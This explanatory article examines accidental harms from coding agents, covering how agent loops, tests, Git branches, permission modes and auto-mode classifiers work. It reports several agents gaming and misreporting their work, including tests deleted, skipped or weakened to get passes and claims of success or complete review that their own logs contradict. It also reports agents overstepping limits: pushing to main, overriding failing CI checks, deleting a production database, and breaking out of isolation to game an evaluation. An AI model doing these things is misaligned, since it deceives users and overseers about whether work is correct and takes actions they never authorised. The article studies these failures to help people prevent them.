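# Accidental harms from coding agents: deleted tests, pushes to main and what they show about specifying goals

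## Coding agents, tests and branches

A coding agent is a language model that works on software with little supervision. It reads files, runs commands and edits code until it reports that it has finished. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two of the best known. The AIDev dataset contains about 933,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) that five such agents created on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code.

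Coding agents occasionally do damage that nobody asked for. Developers repeatedly describe agents deleting tests that their code should have passed and pushing unreviewed changes to main, the branch everyone else relies on.

*That time it tried to delete all my tests* (Jesse, 2026) describes three days in autumn 2025. On the first, Claude Code removed a single check from a test file. On the second, it deleted an entire test file from an active project. On the third, the developer stopped it just before it ran a command to delete everything with "test" in its name. Nobody had told the agent to delete anything. Its standing instructions made all tests its responsibility and equated one failing test with the failure of the project. In Heavybit's *Augmented Coding with Kent Beck*, Beck, a programmer well known for advocating testing, makes a similar complaint. He gives an agent a new test to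 pass and finds that it has commented out a bunch of others, which leaves them in the file but stops them from running.

Karakun's *Coding agent pushed deletion to main* (2026) describes how a coding agent damaged the main branches of two projects. A developer asked Claude Code for a script to tidy a configuration file. The agent wrote the script and a test for it, but the test ran the script for real and pushed a broken configuration to both branches. The agent's first attempt to repair this emptied them. It later restored the files, and no data was permanently lost. When the developer afterwards gave an agent a routine change with no rules about where to push it, that agent also pushed straight to main.

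These are developers' accounts of their own projects. To follow them, a reader needs to know how an agent runs, what a test is, and what happens to code once it reaches main.

### The agent's loop

The model at the centre of a coding agent only produces text. A second program, the harness, surrounds it, offers it tools and runs the commands that it requests. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle as OpenAI's engineers built it for Codex:

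1. The user types a request. The harness puts it at the end of a longer text, the prompt, which also holds general instructions, a description of each tool, a note on which folders the agent may change and when it must ask, and any standing instructions from the user.
2. The model receives the prompt and produces one of two things: a message for the user, or a request to use a tool, such as a command that runs the tests.
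3. If the model has requested a tool, the harness runs it and adds the output to the prompt.
4. The model receives the lengthened prompt, and the cycle repeats, for hundreds of commands if the job needs them.
5. When the model produces a message and requests no further tool, the loop ends and control returns to the user.

The loop ends when the model sends a closing message, such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for", whether or not the work is right. No step compares the result with what the user had in mind. The model receives the user's request as text at the first step, and after that its only new information is the output of its own commands.

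Users of Claude Code keep standing instructions in a file named CLAUDE.md, and users of Codex keep them in AGENTS.md. These instructions are only text, so they influence what the model does without preventing any action. *The Mistake That Made This Necessary* (Birkett, 2025) describes an agent that created one documentation file, committed it on main and pushed it, despite Birkett's written rule against working on main "even for small documentation updates".

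A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a long session may exceed that limit. The harness then compacts the conversation by replacing the history with a shorter version, which may omit details the user mentioned early on.

### Tests and continuous integration

A unit test is a small program that checks one piece of a larger one. Suppose that a shop's software contains a function that applies discounts. A test for it, in the language Python, could look like this:

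```python
def test_discount():
    price = apply_discount(100, percent=20)
    assert price == 80
```

The first line names the test, the second calls the shop's function, and the third is an assertion, a statement that must hold for the test to pass. If the function returns 85, the test fails. A sizable project has hundreds or thousands of tests, which together form its test suite. A program called the test runner runs the suite and reports which tests passed and which failed.

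The test runner reports only on the tests it finds, so a programmer gets a clean report whether they correct the discount function or delete `test_discount` and leave the function as it was. The agent's loop feeds that report back into the prompt, where a summary with no failures looks much the same after the deletion as after the repair. A simple ban on changing tests wouldn't work, because if the shop decides to round its prices differently, the old assertion is wrong and somebody has to rewrite it.

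With continuous integration (CI), a server runs the test suite automatically whenever someone submits a change, and marks the change as passing or failing. Agents are now routinely asked to fix failed CI runs. In *Ask Claude Code to fix CI*, Dzombak (2025) recommends using a short prompt to tell the agent that CI is failing on main and have it find the cause, fix it and commit. An agent connected to GitHub can also push the fix and check whether CI then passes. This saves a good deal of tedious work in small personal projects. It also lets the same agent edit the tests and write to main, the two abilities at issue in the opening cases.

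CI carries risks because its automated jobs may have access to passwords and other secrets, so GitHub's agent, Copilot, does not start them by default. A person must approve each run, which delays the test results, according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026). GitHub therefore added a setting that lets administrators remove the approval requirement.

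Tests also matter during training. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. For programming tasks the score often comes from a test suite, since running tests costs far less than paying people to read the code. Any change that makes the tests pass then earns the score, so tampering with the tests may work as well as fixing the code. Developers can also reward restraint. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes training in which a simulated user made conflicting edits while the model worked, and the model earned a reward for not undoing them.

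### Commits, branches and pushes

Most developers track changes with Git, a program that stores a codebase and its history in a repository. A commit is a saved snapshot of the files, linked to the snapshot before it. A branch is a named line of commits where one person can build a feature without disturbing other people's work. Everybody starts from a shared branch, usually called main, and returns finished work to it. New commits stay on the developer's machine until a push copies them to the server.

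Ordinary mistakes are easy to undo. A developer can revert an unwanted commit, and Git adds a new commit that reverses the old one and leaves the history complete.

A force-push is harder to undo. Normally the server rejects a push if its branch holds commits that the sender's branch lacks. A force-push overrides that rejection and replaces the server's version of the branch with the sender's, which can remove other people's work. Git's more cautious variant, `--force-with-lease`, proceeds only if the server's branch has not changed since the sender's copy last checked it. This protection can fail because code editors and scripts often check the server in the background, which updates the sender's record of the branch without merging the new commits into the sender's own work. When Karakun's developer tried the variant in that situation, the push succeeded and discarded two commits.

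Changes usually enter main through a pull request. The author pushes to a separate branch and proposes to merge it. Colleagues read the changes (code review), CI runs the test suite, and someone merges the branch. Copilot's changes can enter main only this way. According to GitHub, Copilot can push only to a single branch, a human must review and merge what it proposes, and the person who asked for the work cannot approve it.

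Elsewhere the pull request is only a habit, and an agent can skip it unless someone turns on branch protection, a server setting that refuses direct pushes to main. Karakun's developer had left it off on purpose, as many people do on solo projects. Even where protection is on, an agent on a developer's machine commonly pushes with the developer's own credentials. The server treats their pushes the same way, so the agent inherits any right the developer has to bypass the rules. In *The Feature That Has Never Worked*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes seeing this happen. Told that something was broken in production, the agent pushed directly to main and used an administrator's option to override failing CI checks.

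A push to main can also affect users, because many teams connect the branch to a deployment service that builds the software after each new commit and releases it, often within minutes and with no further human step. One of the commits that emptied Karakun's branches triggered such a release on Vercel, a company that hosts websites. The build failed because there was nothing to build, and Vercel kept serving the previous version, which the developer calls "pure luck". Larger organisations can add a human check. Anthropic's *CI/CD integration and deployment* recommends holding each release until a named release manager authorises it. Whether `git push` saves a draft or changes a public website therefore depends on the repository and can't be determined from the text of the command.

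### What an agent may do without asking

When the model requests a command, the harness handles the request according to its permission mode. The simplest arrangement is to ask the user each time. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a manual mode in Claude Code that lets the agent read files freely but requires approval for most edits, commands and uses of the network. This is safe as long as the user reads each request, but people stop paying close attention when there are many, a problem that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

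A sandbox limits what a command can reach, so the harness doesn't need to ask the user for approval as often. Codex runs commands in one by default. OpenAI explains that on a user's own computer, the sandbox blocks network access and confines file changes to the current project. If a command fails under those limits, the user can approve running it with full access. The sandbox covers only the command tool that comes with Codex. Bolin adds that tools from other suppliers must enforce their own limits.

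Full access turns off both the approval prompts and the sandbox. Anthropic calls its setting for this `--dangerously-skip-permissions` and recommends it only inside an isolated machine. Many developers use it anyway because constant approvals disrupt their work, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed*. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux as saying that the unexpected file deletions Codex users had reported occurred most often with full access on and the sandbox off.

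Auto mode is Anthropic's attempt at a compromise. A second model, the classifier, checks risky commands before they run and blocks those that appear to go beyond the request. Auto mode began as a research preview for one type of subscription. By September 2026, Claude Code normally started in auto mode on the Pro, Max and Team plans, while Enterprise customers still start in manual mode.

With their standard rules, the modes treat the two opening cases quite differently:

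| Mode | Removing a check from a test file | Pushing to an unprotected main |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, manual | Asks first | Asks first |
| Claude Code, accept edits | Goes ahead | Asks first |
| Claude Code, auto | Usually goes ahead | Usually goes ahead |
| Claude Code, full access | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| Codex, default sandbox | Goes ahead | Fails without network access unless the user approves |

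Test files are inside the project, the one place where nearly every mode lets the agent write. In auto mode, edits there skip the classifier, although Anthropic's list of blocked actions includes one kind of test tampering: disabling a security test, such as a check on who may log in.

Anthropic's engineers originally listed pushes to main among the actions that bypass review, and auto mode blocked them. Later versions relaxed the rule in stages, and the classifier now lets the agent push to main unless the content breaks another rule, for instance by exposing a password. It still blocks force-pushes. A user can write "don't push" in the conversation, and the classifier will then block pushes until the user lifts the ban. But the classifier looks for that instruction at every check, so the ban is lost if the harness drops the instruction when it compacts the conversation. Anthropic tells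 users who need a guarantee to put a deny rule in the settings, which the harness enforces in every mode.

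## What makes a harm accidental

Nobody asked Claude Code to delete Jesse's test file, so in ordinary English the deletion was an accident. AI safety research uses the word more precisely, in a sense that goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues. They describe an accident as a situation where a human designer had an objective in mind, perhaps only informally, but the system deployed for it produced harmful and unexpected results.

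This definition refers to a person's intention and to an outcome, and leaves aside whatever went on inside the machine. Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by the point at which the design went wrong, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

1. The designer specifies the wrong objective. If the robot earns its reward for an office free of messes, it might disable its own vision so that it finds none.
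2. The designer can tell good results from bad but can't afford to check often. The robot has to decide which stray objects are rubbish, and people only occasionally confirm whether they have lost anything.
3. The objective is right, but the system acts on bad beliefs because its training data were insufficient or unsuitable. Cleaning methods that it learned in offices might be dangerous on a factory floor.

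Coding agents run into all three. Jesse's standing instructions treated one failing test as the failure of the project, and an agent can satisfy them by deleting the test, much as the robot satisfies its reward by going blind. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 93% of the permission requests they see, so humans check less than the number of prompts suggests. Karakun's agent ran a test that turned out to change two real branches.

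In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) object that this way of thinking focuses too much on the designer's intent and the technical design. One of their examples is the self-driving Uber car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. The car's software failed to identify a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, but American investigators named Uber's "inadequate safety culture" as the cause, because the company's managers could monitor the test drivers and rarely did. By the same reasoning, an account of Karakun's emptied branches should include the developer's decision to leave branch protection off. Raji and Dobbe also want accidents judged by their effect on everyone concerned, which would include a colleague who loses commits in a force-push but never gave the agent a goal.

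### Whose intent is missing

In the 2016 definition, a single designer chooses the objective and deploys the system. With a coding agent, a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI trains the model, and a user later gives it a request and standing instructions. Either can specify the goal badly, and the model may or may not have information that its action is unwelcome.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, includes that last point in its definitions. Misuse is harm that a user instructs the system to cause, against the developer's intent. Misalignment is harm that the system itself knowingly causes against the developer's intent. In a mistake, the system doesn't know that its output will cause harm the developer did not intend. For example, an agent running a power grid might overload a line because it doesn't know the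 line needs maintenance. The paper has a separate category, structural risks, for harms that arise between many parties with no single one at fault. It adds that the areas overlap and that real cases will often be mixtures.

If a machine deliberately worked against its makers, the 2016 definition would still count the resulting harm as an accident, because the makers had wanted something else. Shah and colleagues would consider this the central case of misalignment.

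### Anthropic's four causes

Anthropic's engineers needed a similar division for a practical purpose, deciding which commands auto mode should block. They list four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

| Cause | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overeager behaviour | The agent understands the user's goal and tries to help, but takes initiative beyond what the user would approve | It uses a credential that it happened to find |
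| Honest mistake | The agent misjudges the blast radius, which is everything a command can change or destroy | It takes a shared resource for one that exists only for testing |
| Prompt injection | Instructions that an attacker planted in a file, web page or tool output redirect the agent | It sends secret settings to a web address because a file contained that instruction |
| Misaligned model | The agent pursues a goal of its own | None: Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice |

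A harm from a coding agent is accidental when neither the user nor the developer wanted it, no attacker arranged it, and the model was not pursuing a goal of its own. This includes harm from overeager behaviour and honest mistakes. It excludes prompt injection, where an attacker intends the harm, and misalignment, where the model would cause the harm deliberately.

The line between the two kinds of accident is less clear than it appears in the table. One test is whether the action would have been acceptable if the agent's beliefs had been true. If an agent deletes a branch it wrongly believes is its own, the fault lies in the belief, because deleting its own branch would have been fine. If the action would still have exceeded what the user allowed, the agent was overeager.

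Some of Anthropic's own incidents involve both overeagerness and a false belief. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the jobs on a computing cluster, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it. If the job was the user's, deleting it would have been what the user asked for. If it was somebody else's, the agent was wrong about who owned it and had also guessed when it could have asked. In another incident, the agent deleted branches on a server because it misinterpreted an instruction. Anthropic counts this as overeager, but the agent also had a false belief about what the user meant.

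Anthropic's classifier is meant to block the action whatever its cause, but preventing the next incident depends on knowing the cause. Better information about a cluster can correct an agent's false belief about who owns it, but doesn't stop an agent from going beyond its permission.

### Removing a test only to get a pass

Suppose an agent writes, just before it acts, that a test keeps failing and that it will remove the test to get a clean run. None of the four causes fits well. The agent has made no mistake about what the deletion will do, and no attacker is involved. "Overeager" sounds wrong too, because the user wanted working software and deleting the test doesn't help produce it.

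Deleting a test to get a pass is arguably already a mild form of misalignment. Neither the user nor the company that trained the model wants tests removed to hide broken code. The agent's own text describes the deletion as a way to get a pass, so when it acted it had the information that the deletion would repair nothing. Shah and colleagues call it misalignment when a system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, so the deletion qualifies if the lost test counts as harm. They use "know" broadly, to include cases where the system has learned an "instinctive" bias, where training has taught it that a harmful action is good, and where it does not try to hide what it does. An agent that announces the deletion can therefore still be misaligned. The misalignment is mild because a developer can usually recover a deleted test from Git, whereas Shah and colleagues wrote their definitions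 for harms that significantly hurt humanity.

The reply is that deleting the tests was a shortcut, not a goal. Anthropic reserves "misaligned" for an agent that pursues a goal of its own, and this agent's goal, a clean test run, came from the user's request or from the scores used in training. The agent chose a bad way to reach that goal, in one session, when one obstacle was in the way. Jesse's experience gives this some support. He added one line to his standing instructions saying that losing test coverage is worse than a failing test, and he reports that the problem never came back. A model with its own reasons for removing tests would presumably have been harder to correct. But this is one developer's recollection, with no comparison run, and an instruction can suppress a behaviour without removing its cause.

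Part of the dispute is only about what "misalignment" means. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in yet another sense, for any breakdown that becomes visible when a developer objects. By that definition, the deletions became misalignment when Jesse complained about them, whatever the agent knew.

It is still disputed whether shortcuts of this kind stay small and local. That depends partly on whether training that rewards them also produces worse conduct elsewhere, and partly on what the shortcut is. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) cite an incident in which OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to run in isolation, coordinated to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to game an evaluation. They treat it as an extreme form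 of pursuing apparent success over actual success. The reply would also cover those agents, since somebody else had set the score they were pursuing. So even if the reply is correct, it doesn't show that the damage will be small.

Deleting the test was still accidental from the user's and the developer's point of view, because neither wanted it, but it was not a mistake.

### Breaking a rule that it can recite

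Birkett's agent pushed a documentation file to main although his written rule covered exactly that situation. According to the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*, the Replit agent ignored explicit instructions not to alter code. Breaches like these are common among the failures that users notice. In 20,574 real sessions with coding agents, Tang and colleagues found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what the agent did. The most common kind of failure was violating an explicit constraint, which occurred in 38.33% of the episodes. Most of these violations were minor, such as turning a small database change into a full migration, but a few involved destructive commands that nobody had authorised.

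The study is less informative about why the violations happened. A language model assigned the causes, and its labels matched those of human experts on 72% of a test sample. It labelled nearly three quarters of the violations "instruction-following failure", which does little more than restate that a violation occurred. It attributed about 5% to the agent's default behaviour overriding a stated preference, for example when an agent added checks for unusual inputs to a script that was meant to stay minimal.

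When a user asks about a broken rule afterwards, the agent often quotes it word for word. This doesn't show that the agent knowingly broke the rule, because it can read the rule in the conversation or in CLAUDE.md when it answers. If the harness compacted the conversation before the agent acted, the rule may have been missing from the prompt at that point. Even if the rule was in the prompt, it might have had no effect on the command the model produced.

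The order of events in the log is better evidence. If the agent quoted the rule before running the command and then argued for an exception, it broke the rule knowingly, and the case resembles the deleted test. If nothing it wrote between the instruction and the command refers to the rule, a lapse is more likely, and the harm can reasonably be called accidental. That absence isn't proof either, because a model's written reasoning may omit things that influenced its actions.

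### Reporting success after doing damage

When an agent breaks something and then reports success, the damage and the report may deserve different verdicts, because the damage could be an honest mistake even if the report was not.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) describes an agent that a user had asked to repair missing tables in a database. The agent changed the code and said the tables would now exist, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent's routine had been discarding every instruction to the database because each one began with a comment. The agent looked for this problem only after the user challenged it. It had done the work but claimed a result it had never checked.

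Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of a separate random sample of 435 work reports. Most of these cases involved no damage, and a claim can count as unfaithful just for going further than the agent's records.

Inaccurate reports of an agent's own work are harder to excuse. Smyth and colleagues asked twelve models to review sets of files, all small enough to fit into the text a model can take in at once, and to report the scope of their review. They then checked each report against a record of the files the agent had opened. A file counted as reviewed if the agent had seen one line unique to it. Even so, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap.

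These agents had evidence against their claims in their own context. Shah and colleagues' example of misalignment is a system that confidently gives answers it knows to be incorrect. A false claim to have read every file comes close to that, but it matches the example only if having a record in the prompt counts as knowing what the record shows. Smyth and colleagues deliberately define overclaiming to avoid this question. The damage can still be called accidental, but applying that word to a report that contradicts the agent's own log requires an argument.

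An agent that leaves a destructive command out of its closing summary may be concealing it, but the omission is weaker evidence of concealment than a false statement would be, because agents leave out most of what they do. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) examined 5,851 real sessions and found that the closing summary referred to about one action in eleven, whether or not the session later needed human correction.

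### What a confession is worth

After an incident, users often ask the agent why it acted as it did. Answers such as "I panicked" or "I guessed" sound like first-hand accounts, and people repeat them as the explanation.

The model writes such an answer from its prompt, which by then holds the record of the session and the user's question. The record shows which commands ran and in what order, but not the computation that selected them. A model can therefore write a convincing explanation from the record, the question and its general knowledge of how people explain themselves. The question is also usually an accusation. Goedecke, in *Do not yell at the language model*, notes that the Replit user even asked the agent for a grovelling apology letter to Replit's support team.

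A model can apologize for something that never happened. AI Weirdness' *chatgpt will apologize for anything* describes criticizing ChatGPT for urging a startup to hire a giraffe as its chief executive, in a conversation that never took place.

Jesse's case shows the same thing in a coding agent. To find out why Claude Code was deleting tests, Jesse opened five parallel sessions and pasted the same accusing question into each. Four gave nearly the same answer. He no longer has the logs, but in his paraphrase, the instructions made the agent anxious about failing tests, and tests that don't exist can't fail. He remembers only that the fifth answer was odd. The sessions were new, so they were explaining deletions made by other sessions. They shared his instructions and his question, which is enough to explain why four of them agreed.

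The explanation may still have been correct, since the deletions stopped after a change to the instructions that was based on it. But this evidence would be equally good if a colleague had suggested the change.

Some models also confess to things that aren't true of them. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports how often three models admitted to four traits, such as inventing citations, that nobody had trained them to have. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct confessed on 17.5 to 20% of the relevant questions, and two Qwen models on at most 2.5%. How far an admission can be trusted therefore depends a good deal on the model.

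*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) sets out a condition that a confession must meet to be evidence of cause: the self-report must accurately describe an internal state, and that state must have helped cause the report. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a test in which a model correctly reported its own temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. A different model could infer the setting just as well from only the prompt and the resulting text, so the first model could have been right without examining its internal state.

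The best evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. Their idea is that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do next. A model judges, for instance, whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model then predicts how the first will judge a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

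gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 84% with it, the gain is 0.04 / 0.20, or 20%. Mayne and colleagues measured gains of 11 to 37% across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model's own explanations contain some information an outsider lacks.

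Between 5 and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning they led every predictor to the wrong answer. GPT-5.2 was given a scenario in which a car would kill four men unless it swerved into four women. It chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the men and women were switched.

This is a reason not to dismiss self-explanations altogether, but the experiment differs from a case where an agent says "I panicked". The models in the experiment explained a choice between two answers to a short question, with no angry user demanding to know what had gone wrong. An agent's confession concerns one command among perhaps hundreds, and nobody checks the explanation against what the agent would have done in a slightly different session.

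Other recent work is similarly divided. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) collects results in favour, including one in which models trained on insecure code could state that the code they write is insecure. But that is knowledge of a general tendency, whereas a confession is a claim about the cause of a particular act. The results on causes are worse. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), fine-tuned models had trouble describing the factors behind their decisions, even when they had correctly identified those factors as influential. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that the same model can give different explanations for the same input on different runs, as Jesse's fifth session did.

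The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence that models have privileged access to their own states mixed. It compares this evidence with Nisbett and Wilson's experiments of the 1970s, in which people confidently gave reasons for their choices that demonstrably weren't the causes. It also describes studies in which models used hints that researchers had planted about the right answer, but acknowledged this in only a minority of their reasoning traces, the text a model writes before it answers. So what an agent writes before a command should also be read with caution, though it has the advantage of not being a response to an accusation.

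Confessions are more useful for establishing what happened. Yang and colleagues started with cases in which an agent admitted making a false claim after a user challenged it, because the admission identified the claim to check. They then compared each claim with the agent's records, which were inconclusive for 56 of 395 claims. Anthropic withholds the agent's messages from its classifier entirely, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve a command. When the engineers tried including those messages and the output of the agent's tools, the classifier was worse at catching overeager actions.

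A user can check a coding agent's statement "I deleted the test file" in Git within seconds. Checking the explanation "because I was anxious" requires an experiment in which the user runs the same task many times, with and without the instruction suspected of causing the deletion, and counts the deletions in each case.

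## What "make the tests pass" leaves out

Taken literally, "make the tests pass" leaves open whether to change the program or the tests, although it sounds like a request to repair the program.

In the simplest case, each test pairs an input with the output the program should give for it. Any combination of program and test suite literally satisfies the instruction if the program passes every test in the suite. But the user wants a correct program and an unchanged test suite, because the tests are the user's evidence that the program is correct.

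An agent that can edit both the program and the tests can satisfy the instruction "make the tests pass" by changing either. Deleting a test can't make a passing program fail, so each deletion leaves the set of passing programs the same or larger. Once no tests are left, every program passes, including the broken one the user wanted fixed.

Passing tests are evidence that a program is correct only because a faulty program would probably have failed them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of an agent's repairs are correct, correct repairs always pass, and one in ten faulty repairs also passes. Of 100 repairs, 50 correct ones and 5 faulty ones pass, so a user who sees the tests pass can be about 91% confident in the repair. If the agent deletes every test that a faulty repair fails, all 100 repairs pass, and the user's confidence should fall to 50%.

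Holding t fixed still doesn't guarantee a correct p, since a suite checks only a limited number of inputs. *The Verification Horizon*, a 2026 paper by the Qwen language model team, distinguishes false positives, where incorrect solutions pass the tests, from false negatives, where correct ones fail. It argues that tests are always a measurable proxy for what somebody wants. Part of what a maintainer wants may exist only in offline discussions or the project's habits, which the agent doesn't see.

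### One bug and five patches

Take the shop's discount function again, and suppose that a programmer wrote it like this:

```python
def apply_discount(price, percent):
    return price - percent
```

The function subtracts the percentage as if it were a sum of money. The earlier test, 20% off a price of 100, doesn't reveal the bug, because 100 − 20 happens to be the right answer. A test with a cheaper item does:

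```python
def test_cheap_item():
    assert apply_discount(50, percent=20) == 40
```

The function returns 30, so this test fails while the project's other 199 tests pass. The user tells an agent to make the tests pass. Any of these five patches will do it:

```python
# 1. Correct fix
def apply_discount(price, percent):
    return price * (100 - percent) / 100

# 2. Special-casing
def apply_discount(price, percent):
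    if price == 50 and percent == 20:
        return 40
    return price - percent

# 3. Weakened assertion
def test_cheap_item():
    assert apply_discount(50, percent=20) < 50

# 4. Skipped test
@pytest.mark.skip(reason="flaky")
def test_cheap_item():
    assert apply_discount(50, percent=20) == 40

# 5. Deleted test
# (test_cheap_item no longer exists)
```

Special-casing means writing code that returns the expected answers only for the tested inputs. The last three patches are test tampering, because they change the tests so that they pass and leave the bug in place.

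Suppose the user also has a test that the agent never saw, which checks that 10% off a price of 200 gives 180. A reviewer can read the diff, which lists the lines that a change adds and removes.

| Patch | Visible result | Unseen test | What a reviewer sees in the diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct fix | 200 passed | Passes (180) | One changed line in the function |
| Special-casing | 200 passed | Fails (190) | A new condition in the function, containing the test's own numbers |
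| Weakened assertion | 200 passed | Fails (190) | `== 40` changed to `< 50` in the test; function untouched |
| Skipped test | 199 passed, 1 skipped | Fails (190) | One new line above the test; function untouched |
| Deleted test | 199 passed | Fails (190) | Two lines gone from the test file; function untouched |

Pytest, the test runner in this example, reports all five runs as successful. Special-casing and the weakened assertion don't even change the number of passing tests. Pytest does return an error if it finds no tests, so an agent that emptied the whole suite would be detected, but deleting one test out of 200 doesn't cause an error.

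The unseen test separates the correct fix from the other four patches, but a reviewer has to read the diff to distinguish among those four. An edited assertion is obvious in a five-line change but looks like routine upkeep in a 500-line one. Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, reports in his newsletter letter *Agentic Coding and Agentic Software Testing Go Together* that his teams have seen an agent change test code to make the tests easier to pass.

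Locking the test file would stop an agent from weakening, skipping or deleting tests, but it wouldn't prevent special-casing, which leaves the tests unchanged. Adding more tests would discourage special-casing, because an agent would need a new condition for each test, and that soon becomes more work than a real fix. It wouldn't prevent deletion, since an agent that can edit the file can delete 20 tests as easily as one.

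### Goodhart's law and specification gaming

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people start aiming at it. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reworded it and Marilyn Strathern made it popular. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) reproduces Goodhart's own version, which is that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control.

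Software that passes its tests usually works, as long as programmers get the tests to pass by fixing the code. When an agent aims only for passing tests and has easier ways to get them than fixing the code, passing tests become poor evidence that the software works.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe several mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, and one of them, metric manipulation, fits test tampering closely. Somebody sets the measure directly and leaves the thing it measured unchanged, as when a teacher changes pupils' grades without improving their learning. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect if the person who manipulates the measure isn't the one who set the target. The name comes from a possibly untrue story about colonial India, where a reward for dead cobras led people to breed them. In their model of the cobra effect, the agent changes something that influences the measure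 but that the person offering the incentive had treated as constant. A user who asks for passing tests treats the tests themselves as constant.

The damage this does can vary. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when pushing the measure too far is useless for the real goal, and strong when it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how the gap between goal and measure is distributed, and that the strong version becomes more likely if very large gaps are not too rare. The theorem is about numerical scores, so it applies only loosely to a test report, but the distinction is useful. Skipping the discount test does nothing for today's customers, who were already paying the wrong price. Deleting it also does harm later, because no test will catch the bug if somebody fixes it and it comes back.

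The second idea comes from AI research. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term in its title as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of the paper's examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, measured when the arm wasn't touching the block. Instead of stacking the red block, the arm flipped it over, which also raised its bottom face.

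Goodhart's law explains why a measure that used to be informative stops being so. Specification gaming can happen in a single run, without a past correlation breaking down, because the fault is in the specification. Krakovna and colleagues stress that the learning algorithm has done its job in such cases, and that a better algorithm may find a flaw that a poorer one would miss. A developer therefore can't assume that a more capable agent will make a careless instruction safer.

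Special-casing is the closest parallel to the flipped block. The agent leaves the specification unchanged and finds a shortcut that satisfies it. A more detailed specification helps in such cases. The Lego researchers could also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the shop could add the test with a price of 200.

Deleting the test differs because the agent changes the specification itself. Krakovna and colleagues point out that task designers commonly assume the agent can't affect the specification. That holds in a sealed simulator, but in the real world every specification has a physical form, such as a reward function stored on a computer. They call manipulating that form reward tampering, and their extreme example is a very advanced system that takes over its own computer and sets its reward to a high value. A coding agent's opportunity is much more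 ordinary, because its specification is a file in the project folder that almost every permission mode lets it edit.

Neither idea predicts how often a given agent will choose deletion over repair, which depends partly on how its developer trained it.

### When a test should go

Krakovna and colleagues place surprising solutions on a spectrum from ingenious to undesirable, and say there is no objective way to tell the ingenious ones from the undesirable ones. Deleting a failing test raises the same problem, because it can be tampering or ordinary maintenance.

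Most legitimate deletions happen because the tested code is gone. If the shop abolishes discounts and removes `apply_discount`, the test has nothing to call. For *Understanding Test Deletion in Java Applications* (2025), Bhatta, Kendemah and Jha examined 449,592 commits in seven open-source projects and confirmed 24,431 deleted tests by hand. In six of the projects, 91.4% of the deleted tests were obsolete in this sense. Another 7% were passing tests the developers had presumably judged redundant, but removing a fifth of these lowered the share of code the suite exercised or its ability to detect bugs. Only 1.6% were failing tests, all placeholders in a single project.

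These developers hardly ever deleted a failing test in a commit while the code it tested was still there. An agent that does this departs from normal practice, so a reviewer has good reason to ask why. But the study looked only at each project's default branch, so it would miss a test that somebody deleted and restored before merging.

Flaky tests, which pass on some runs and fail on others with no change to the code, are a harder case. *You should delete tests* (2025) argues that tests exist to give people confidence in a change, and that a flaky test undermines that confidence because developers learn to dismiss its failures, even when the code really is broken. The essay recommends deleting the test and writing a better one if the feared bug appears. That is reasonable if the randomness comes from the test, but it can also come from the program, for instance when two processes occasionally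 write to the same record at once. In that case, the failures come from a real bug. The label is also easy to misuse. The skipped test above is marked "flaky", although it fails every time.

Sometimes a test's expected value is wrong. Suppose somebody had typed `== 45` in the discount test. A correct function would then fail, and an agent that may not edit tests could make the test pass only by breaking the function or adding a special case for the test. The Qwen Team found coding tasks with this problem, where the tests expected output containing typos.

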